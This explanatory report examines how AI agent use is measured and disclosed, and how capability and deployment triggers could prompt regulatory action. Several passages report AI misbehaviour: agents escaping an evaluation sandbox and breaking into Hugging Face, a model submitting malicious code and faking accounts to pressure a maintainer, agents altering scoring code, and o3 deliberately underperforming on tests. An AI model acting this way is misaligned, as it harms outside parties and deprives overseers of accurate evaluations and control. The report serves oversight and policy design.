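The best-known case is Nate, a shopping app that promised to complete purchases on any online shop with a single tap and would now be called a shopping agent. In *Tech CEO Charged in Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025), federal prosecutors in New York announced fraud charges against its founder, Albert Saniger. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI handled the purchases, when the true automation rate was effectively zero and workers in a call centre in the Philippines completed the orders by hand. The US Securities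 and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a parallel civil case.

A count of Nate's purchases would not have exposed this, because real customers were buying from real shops, unlike in the manufactured payments on the Base blockchain. The only doubt was whether software was placing the orders. An analyst who included them in a total of agent payments would have overstated agents' access to money.

In January 2025 the SEC also found that Presto Automation, a listed company, had misled investors about a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said the system removed the need for human order-taking, but most orders required human help. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI.

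Consumer protection law covers claims to buyers. In August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission sued Air AI, which sold conversational software that it said could replace human sales staff. The case comes close to being about agents, though much of it concerned promises about customers' earnings and refunds. Cases like these punish specific falsehoods. A vendor that calls a simple chatbot an "agent" is much harder to prosecute, because the word has no fixed legal meaning.

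### What companies disclose about autonomy and safeguards

Staufer and colleagues rated agents' autonomy on a five-level scale based on the user's role, from directing the work (level 1) to only observing (level 5). Chat assistants mostly fell at levels 1 to 3, and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. The level can change within one product. On business platforms, people design an agent step by step, at level 1 or 2, but the finished agent may run at levels 3 to 5, starting whenever an email arrives. A vendor can therefore describe the same product as closely supervised or highly autonomous, depending on whether it means the design stage or the finished agent.

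There was much less public information on safeguards than on features. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information on outside testing for 23. Nine agents had published scores on capability tests, but only four had safety documents about the agent itself rather than the underlying model. Four agents could run autonomously but had no documented stop mechanism. Business platforms had the largest gaps, with no public information for 66% of safety entries, compared with 44% for chat products.

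The researchers invited every company to correct its entry, but only four made substantive comments. The Index relies on public documents and doesn't test the products, so a safeguard may exist even where an entry is blank. It also could not detect a case like Nate's, because a company with convincing documentation and a hidden call centre might pass.

Simons and colleagues looked at one company, Microsoft, in more depth. They searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords and sorted 142 relevant excerpts under 16 indicators, such as how much autonomy agents have and how quickly someone can halt them. They chose Microsoft partly because it publishes unusually detailed material, so any gaps would be more informative.

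The documents covered agents' identities and pre-release evaluation well, but were weak on firm limits, emergency shutdown, incident disclosure and compensation for people harmed. For example, models that reach Microsoft's critical risk level face "further review and mitigations" rather than a ban on deployment. The word "remediation" appeared often, but generally meant fixing a security problem, not compensating people. Simons and colleagues observe that coverage was strongest where safety fits the company's product strategy. Microsoft sells tools for managing agents' identities, but a promise to compensate victims would only cost it money.

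Simons and colleagues studied what Microsoft discloses and could not check what it does. They did not test whether a second reader would sort the excerpts the same way, and they leave that for future work. Evidence from one company can't establish a pattern across the industry, though other firms face similar incentives.

### Overstating to investors and understating to regulators

Investors and buyers tend to reward autonomy, while regulators may attach duties to it. Microsoft's marketing describes agents as "digital workers" and encourages customers to give them more autonomy. Its documents are less clear about which risky decisions strictly require a person.

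A company can give investors and regulators different impressions of its agent without lying. It could tell investors that the agent resolves 90% of customer requests without staff, and tell a regulator that staff oversee the agent's decisions. Both statements could be true if staff can open any case but rarely do. The regulator would learn more from the number of cases staff opened.

Some companies have reason to hide their agents. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 products had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI, and that six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Prosecutors, by contrast, accused Nate of passing off human work as automated. Reported numbers can therefore be too high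 or too low, and no standard correction will fix both errors.

### Definitions, audits and liability

A standard definition would help with honest confusion about what counts as an agent. The four requirements that Staufer and colleagues used are a reasonable start. An agent must work with little supervision, pursue a complex goal, change things outside the conversation and handle varied tasks. A count also needs a rule about activity, such as including only agents that completed a task in the past 28 days. Companies could get around that rule by scheduling idle agents to do trivial tasks, such as renaming a file, much as staff can pad token totals, so the count should include a breakdown by type of action.

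The Census Bureau could add a question about agents to its existing survey. With about 20,000 responses every two weeks, it could estimate a 5% adoption rate to within roughly 0.3 percentage points, leaving aside any bias from businesses that don't respond. This would show whether agents were spreading among small firms, which McKinsey's sample can't do well. Respondents would still have to recognise an agent, and the 2025 rewording showed how much the results depend on the exact question.

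Auditors can test claims that survey researchers have to take on trust, and checking a count of agents need not be expensive. Suppose a firm claims that at least half of its 10,000 agents are in regular use, when only 50 are. An auditor who picks 20 at random will probably find none in use. If the claim were true, the chance of finding none would be about one in a million.

Hidden human labour leaves traces in a company's accounts. If a person needs three minutes to complete a purchase, 10,000 purchases a day require 500 hours of work, or more than 60 eight-hour shifts. Somebody has to pay for those shifts, so an auditor could compare contractors' invoices with the claimed rate of automation. Orders that slow down at the end of a shift would also suggest that people are doing the work. Outsiders would need access to the company's records to make either check.

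Legal liability already gives companies a reason not to make up automation rates. It does little to discourage statements that are true but uninformative, such as the number of agents created. Tougher penalties could reduce disclosure, because a company that publishes nothing about its agents' safeguards can't be penalized for making false statements about them. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed.

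Companies could be required to use the same definitions and figures for agents in statements to investors and reports to regulators, and to accept liability for both. This could address the incentives to overstate agent use to investors and understate it to regulators. A firm that claimed 10,000 autonomous agents would have to explain who supervises them, and if it reported only 50 to regulators, it would have to give shareholders the same figure.

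## Deployment indicators and capability tests as triggers for action

More honest company figures would reduce harm only if somebody had to act on them. A trigger is a threshold, agreed in advance, that calls for a specified response when it is crossed. Regulators and companies can base triggers on deployment indicators or on capability evaluations, and the choice affects how early they act and which harms they miss.

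### The parts of a trigger and its two errors

A trigger has four parts:

- The measure is the number somebody tracks, such as the monthly count of payments that agents make without approval.
- The threshold is the value at which something has to happen.
- The response is what has to happen, which could be anything from better record-keeping to switching the agents off.
- The responsible body checks the number and makes sure the response takes place.

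Many proposals lack some of these parts. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they suggested a measure but did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

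A trigger can make people act too early or too late. Acting too early imposes a burden with no benefit. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", which is why it wants rules that bind its competitors too. Acting too late means the harm has already happened or has grown too large for the planned response to contain.

How much evidence a response needs depends on its cost. If a response costs E and would prevent harm worth B if the risk is live, it is worthwhile when the chance p that the risk is live satisfies:

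p > E / B

Suppose that keeping better payment records costs $1 million and would prevent $100 million of harm if the risk is live. Keeping them is worthwhile if the chance that the risk is live is above 1%. If pausing all payment agents costs $100 million and would prevent $400 million of harm, the chance has to be above 25% for the pause to be worthwhile. Using one threshold for both responses would therefore start the record-keeping too late or the pause too early.

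### Capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

The main capability triggers in use are those in frontier safety frameworks. A developer lists dangerous abilities in advance, tests its models for them, and commits to stronger safeguards if a model has one. One example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and use biological or chemical weapons. To test for this, a developer can ask novices to attempt a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without. If 10% succeeded without it and 25% with it (invented figures), the model would have raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, which the developer could compare with its threshold for stronger safeguards.

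Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It calls such promises if-then commitments and notes that they rely on accurate evaluations.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as published in April 2025, had two capability levels. Models with "High" capability needed safeguards before deployment, and models with "Critical" capability also needed them during development. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over the "High" requirements after GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk in February 2026. Safety experts said the company had failed to add the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently over long periods, which it said the model had not demonstrated.

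The second condition had no agreed numerical threshold, so outsiders couldn't settle the argument with a measurement. OpenAI could have specified one, such as a time horizon in METR's tests.

The responsible body can also change. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the framework had belonged to a preparedness team that OpenAI dissolved in July. When OpenAI first disclosed its part in the breach that month, it said its Safety and Security Committee and Safety Advisory Group would take part in the review. Both bodies still existed, but they would judge OpenAI's conduct under rules that OpenAI could rewrite.

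### Reach thresholds in European law

European law contains two well-known triggers based on reach, meaning how many people or businesses can use a product.

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists seven criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk. Most concern the model itself, including its size, training data and benchmark results, but two concern its reach. One is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market, which the law presumes once the developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The other is the number of registered end-users.

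A model that passes 10,000 business users meets one of the criteria the European Commission considers when deciding whether to designate it, but passing that number doesn't impose any duties by itself. The developer of a designated model must test it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act also has a more direct trigger, based on training. If a developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model, the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. Under the Act's timetable, the duties began to apply in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026. The Commission can update the Annex XIII criteria without a new law.

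As a deployment indicator, the 10,000 figure has the same weakness as a vendor's count of agents created. It counts businesses that could use the model, including any that never do. It also counts each business once, whether it is a bank with ten million customers or a shop with one employee. Annex XIII's criterion on capabilities is more relevant to agentic risk because it mentions a model's autonomy and the tools it can access, but it sets no threshold for either.

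The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, sets a threshold for online platforms and search engines of 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Services publish their user numbers every six months, and the Commission designates those above the threshold. A designated service must assess each year the systemic risks it creates, reduce them, pay for an independent audit and give approved researchers access to data.

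These duties start four months after the Commission notifies the service. In that time, a service whose users doubled every six months would gain almost 60% more users. The delay therefore matters more for a new agent product than for a mature social network. The threshold also counts users whether or not they let an agent act for them. OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, but people can search without giving an agent the power to change anything.

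Both laws have a fixed numerical threshold and an outside body with legal powers, which company frameworks often lack. The Digital Services Act also has an exit rule, under which a service loses its status after a full year below the threshold.

### The case for acting on capability

Capability triggers leave time to prepare because a developer can test a model before anyone outside the company uses it, while a deployment indicator changes only after use has begun. If agents have the deployment overhang that Anthropic describes, months could pass between a capability trigger and a deployment trigger, long enough to build monitoring tools or train reviewers.

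Capability tests also cover misuse that takes too few tool calls to show up in usage figures. Timing matters even more with open models, because nobody can recall the copies once a developer has published a model for download. A trigger based on evidence of harmful use therefore comes too late to stop the release.

Internal use is another reason to test early, because public counts don't include it and an agent inside an AI company may have access to the company's most valuable systems.

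Triggers based on capability tests depend on accurate scores. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reviewed hundreds of records of agents' test runs and found that some agents scored too high because they found the answers online or altered the scoring code, while others scored too low because a tool was missing or the scoring was faulty. One bug caused a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If an error of that size lowered scores proportionally, a model with a true score of 55% would get 46% and stay below a 50% threshold.

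A model may also underperform deliberately. In one of the records Kirgis and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because it would be penalised for doing too well. A developer who looked only at the score would underestimate the model's ability.

Even an accurate score can be a poor measure of how dangerous an agent is. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same score as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of a project. They recommend that evaluators examine what the agent did as well as whether it succeeded. That would make capability tests more useful as triggers, and the records of the agent's actions could also show how often it exceeded its permissions.

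### The case for acting on deployment

Deployment triggers are based on people's actual exposure to risk. Strict controls on accounting agents protect nobody if no company uses the agents. Capability thresholds can also miss risks from agents already in use. Deleting files, as in the Swedish television accident, requires very little ability, so a threshold designed for catastrophic risks would never have applied. A record of which agents could delete files on production servers might have prompted someone to add a check.

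In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of societal change will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. If they are right, test scores are a poor guide to when harm will occur. Two industries with access to the same model could face very different risks if only one has reorganised its work around agents.

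They also see a growing gap between AI performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first trial of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced. A trigger based on checkable tasks could therefore fire well before agents are useful, or dangerous, in open-ended work.

Kapoor and colleagues favour resilience, which means preparing society to withstand failures and misuse. They criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed and try to protect them from disruption, giving resistance to self-driving cars as an example. Their argument doesn't imply that governments should cap use as it grows. A deployment trigger fits this view best if the response is, say, a tested backup system or a faster way to reverse payments.

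Narayanan went further in a debate with Ajeya Cotra, Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, where he said we should assume that every model will be capable of escaping and copying itself. Anyone who assumes this is in effect treating the capability threshold for those abilities as crossed. They would still need to measure access, use and oversight, which deployment indicators try to track.

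The main drawback of using deployment indicators as triggers is that the data arrive late, since many of the indicators are published monthly or quarterly, if at all. Companies can also change several of them easily, and a deployment trigger gives a company a reason to use its agents where that use isn't measured.

### Two tests that harmed or threatened outsiders

Two incidents in July 2026 show what each kind of trigger can miss.

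During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model the company never intended to release. The agents were trying to find solutions to the evaluation's tasks and had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

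No public deployment indicator could have given a warning, because the model had no customers. It wouldn't have appeared in a payment record, an agent registry or a survey, and its web requests would have been far too few to affect Cloudflare's totals.

OpenAI's internal records contained warning signs. In late May, a team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, about six weeks before the agents first broke into a system belonging to another company's customer on 9 July. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, 12 days before the intrusion. Staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

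Two simple counts could have served as triggers. One is the number of connections from agents that were supposed to have none, where any value above zero is a warning. The other is the number of tokens used per unsolved task. OpenAI found that the incident was driven mainly by agents that used an extremely large amount of reasoning. Of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board, 93% came from a group of 198 that its models had never solved, out of 898 in the evaluation. A cap on tokens per unsolved task might have ended many of those runs early.

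OpenAI already had the alert, so a better measure would not have been enough. The company had no agreed response, and the information didn't reach the right people. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the earlier messages were. It concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

A capability trigger had arguably fired months earlier, when GPT-5.3-Codex reached the "high" level. But OpenAI runs capability evaluations partly to decide which safeguards a model needs, so it ran them with reduced safeguards, and the harm came from the testing itself.

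The second incident took place during a test at the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access, and its cybersecurity safeguards were turned off for the test. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October 2026, the institute said that no harm had resulted.

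The volume of activity would have been useless as a warning here, since one agent in one test was enough. Only a deployment indicator that recorded what the agent had access to could have given advance warning. A count of test runs that combined open internet access with disabled safeguards would have risen before the agent did anything wrong, and a rule could have required a second person to approve each such run.

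In both cases, people treated evaluation as a step before deployment. Both agents were already deployed by Chan and colleagues' definition, which includes use inside one organisation. An agent under test with real tools and a route to the internet needs the same limits on access as an agent in regular use.

### Errors that grow with ordinary use

Capability tests are least useful for harms that appear only when many people use agents normally. Suppose agents manage savings for a bank's customers and move money whenever another bank looks safer or pays more interest. An agent that moves one customer's £5,000 is acting correctly and would pass a test, but thousands of agents reacting to the same false rumour could cause a bank run.

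Let s be the share of the bank's deposits that agents can move without asking, and m the share of that money that moves together. The share of deposits that leaves is:

Outflow = s × m

In this invented example, the bank can pay out 8% of its deposits in a day, and m is 60% because most of the agents use the same model. The bank is in danger once s reaches 13.3% (0.08 / 0.6). The agents' ability may stay the same while s rises from 1% to that level, in which case only a deployment indicator would show the danger approaching.

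The threshold has to be lower than 13.3%, because a response takes time. If D is the danger level, r the time the response takes and g the time in which agents' share doubles, the threshold T should be at most:

T = D / 2^(r/g)

With agents' share doubling every six months, a response that takes a year must start when the share reaches 3.3%, while one that takes three months can wait until 9.4%. This is a practical reason to combine capability tests with deployment indicators. If a capability test prompts the regulator to prepare the response early, the costly step can wait until use is much higher, which reduces the risk of imposing it unnecessarily.

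Growth can also speed up. If the share doubled every three months instead, the one-year response would need a threshold of 0.8%, which might be too small to measure reliably. A threshold of 6.7% could still work for the three-month response.

No bank can manage this risk alone. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish three settings by who governs the agents. In the first, one organisation controls all of them. In the second, several organisations share rules, as on a trading platform. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. A bank can test and halt its own agents, but customers' savings agents belong to the third setting, where the bank controls neither the model nor the instructions. Reid and colleagues warn that some failures in this setting emerge across a whole population of agents and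 that no one organisation's controls can address them.

The responsible body would therefore need totals across banks, broken down by the underlying model, because ten banks where savings agents control 8% of deposits could be more fragile together than one bank where they control 12%. The scan of public tools in the UK monitoring trial could show that these agents were becoming easier to build, but banks would have to supply the figures for deposits.

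### Perplexity as a shared capability yardstick

OpenAI's suggested measure for its limits is much further removed from use than any deployment indicator. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to p_T are the probabilities that the model gave to each of the T tokens that actually came next, then:

Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(−1/T)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better. Developers usually report the logarithm of this number, called pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text.

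*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposes using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards, and publishes OpenAI's own figures. Developers would agree not to pass a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that perplexity, an old measure, has kept tracking progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

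Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures in return and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to using it as the basis for a limit.

One problem with a limit on loss is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's response to the idea of an AI speed limit, says that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. It also says that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though GPT-4.5 was the weaker model. Reinforcement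 learning is also where models learn much of what makes them useful as agents, including how to use tools over many steps.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the measure by changing training in ways that make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Suppose a developer trains a model to give every correct token 80% of its former probability and spreads the rest over nonsense tokens that its software later filters out. Perplexity rises by 25% (1 / 0.8 = 1.25), for example from 8 to 10, but the model is as capable as before. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never outputs the letter "Z" has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

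An auditor would spot either trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones. They note that it may be unclear what counts as gaming if a company changes how it splits text into tokens or trains its model to predict something else. They want technical auditors who can read the training code and data.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to cause misaligned behaviour. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face break-in and found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their restrictions, which supports Kaplan's concern.

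Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit. They argue that ignoring later training makes the proposal incomplete but not harmful, and that a basic standard could improve over time. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then advance very quickly once it was lifted or broken.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, roughly estimates that a cap might at most halve the speed of progress. Capability scores rose about half as fast among open reasoning models with the same perplexity as among the best open models overall. Ivanov isn't sure that this result applies to the leading closed models, or that it would hold once companies had put all their effort into other methods.

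Kaplan proposes tracking three things besides loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The third is partly a deployment indicator, because it depends on how much work researchers hand to agents. Loss and the first two measures would not show whether an agent had access to a bank account. Even a well-audited version of the proposal would therefore need a separate measure of access and use to deal with agentic risk.

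### A combined trigger for savings agents

A combined rule uses capability tests to decide when to prepare and deployment indicators to decide when to escalate. This example applies the rule to the savings agents described above, with invented thresholds and a financial regulator as the responsible body.

| Stage | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | An agent completes 60% of bank-transfer tasks in an outside tester's evaluation | Within three months, banks start reporting agents' share of deposits and build a way to limit agents' withdrawals |
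| Escalate | Agents can move 9% of a bank's deposits without approval, or 4% if oversight is weak | The bank switches on a daily limit for withdrawals by agents |
| Halt | An agent acts outside the systems it has permission to use | Whoever runs the agent stops it at once, and somebody outside the team reviews the case |

The 9% comes from the earlier formula, rounded down, assuming preparation has cut the response time to three months. Oversight counts as weak if the bank's staff stop fewer than 70% of planted faults in time. A planted fault could be a simulated burst of withdrawals based on a false rumour.

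The halt stage doesn't depend on the other two. Neither a test score nor a share of deposits would have stopped the two July incidents, but a rule to stop at the first unauthorised connection could have ended OpenAI's evaluation weeks before the break-in.

Suppose an agent scores 66% in the evaluation. Preparation begins, and after three months five banks are due to report.

| Bank | Agents' share of deposits | Planted faults stopped in time | Result |
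|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 90% | No limit |
| B | 6% | 55% | Limit, because oversight is weak and the share is above 4% |
| C | 10% | 95% | Limit, because the share is above 9% |
| D | 6% | Not reported | Limit, because missing oversight data count as weak oversight |
| E | Not reported | Not reported | Limit after 30 days |

Banks A and B have the same exposure but get different results, which could not happen under a rule based only on reach. Banks D and E show how the rule handles missing data. Treating a missing figure as high gives a bank a reason to report, and the regulator can lift the limit as soon as acceptable figures arrive. If missing figures were treated as low, a bank near the threshold would do best by reporting nothing. The 30 days allow for honest technical faults.

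The same principle applies to capability. If nobody has tested a new model, the regulator assumes that it passes 60% and preparation begins. The assumption is reasonable because the response is record-keeping, which takes little effort. It would be harder to justify if the response were a ban.

Some data will be missing because nobody can report them. A bank may not know that a customer's agent has logged in with the customer's password. The regulator could estimate the hidden share by surveying customers, as payment networks could by surveying cardholders. If the survey suggested that agents controlled 8% of deposits at Bank A instead of the reported 6%, the bank would still be under the limit, but with much less room for growth.

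Banks will also look for ways to stay below the thresholds. A bank could ask customers to approve a year of transfers with one click and then report every transfer as approved. The rule should count only approvals of a specific transfer. It should also keep a limit in place until the bank has been under the threshold for two quarters in a row, so the bank can't escape it by switching off its agents on the day it reports.
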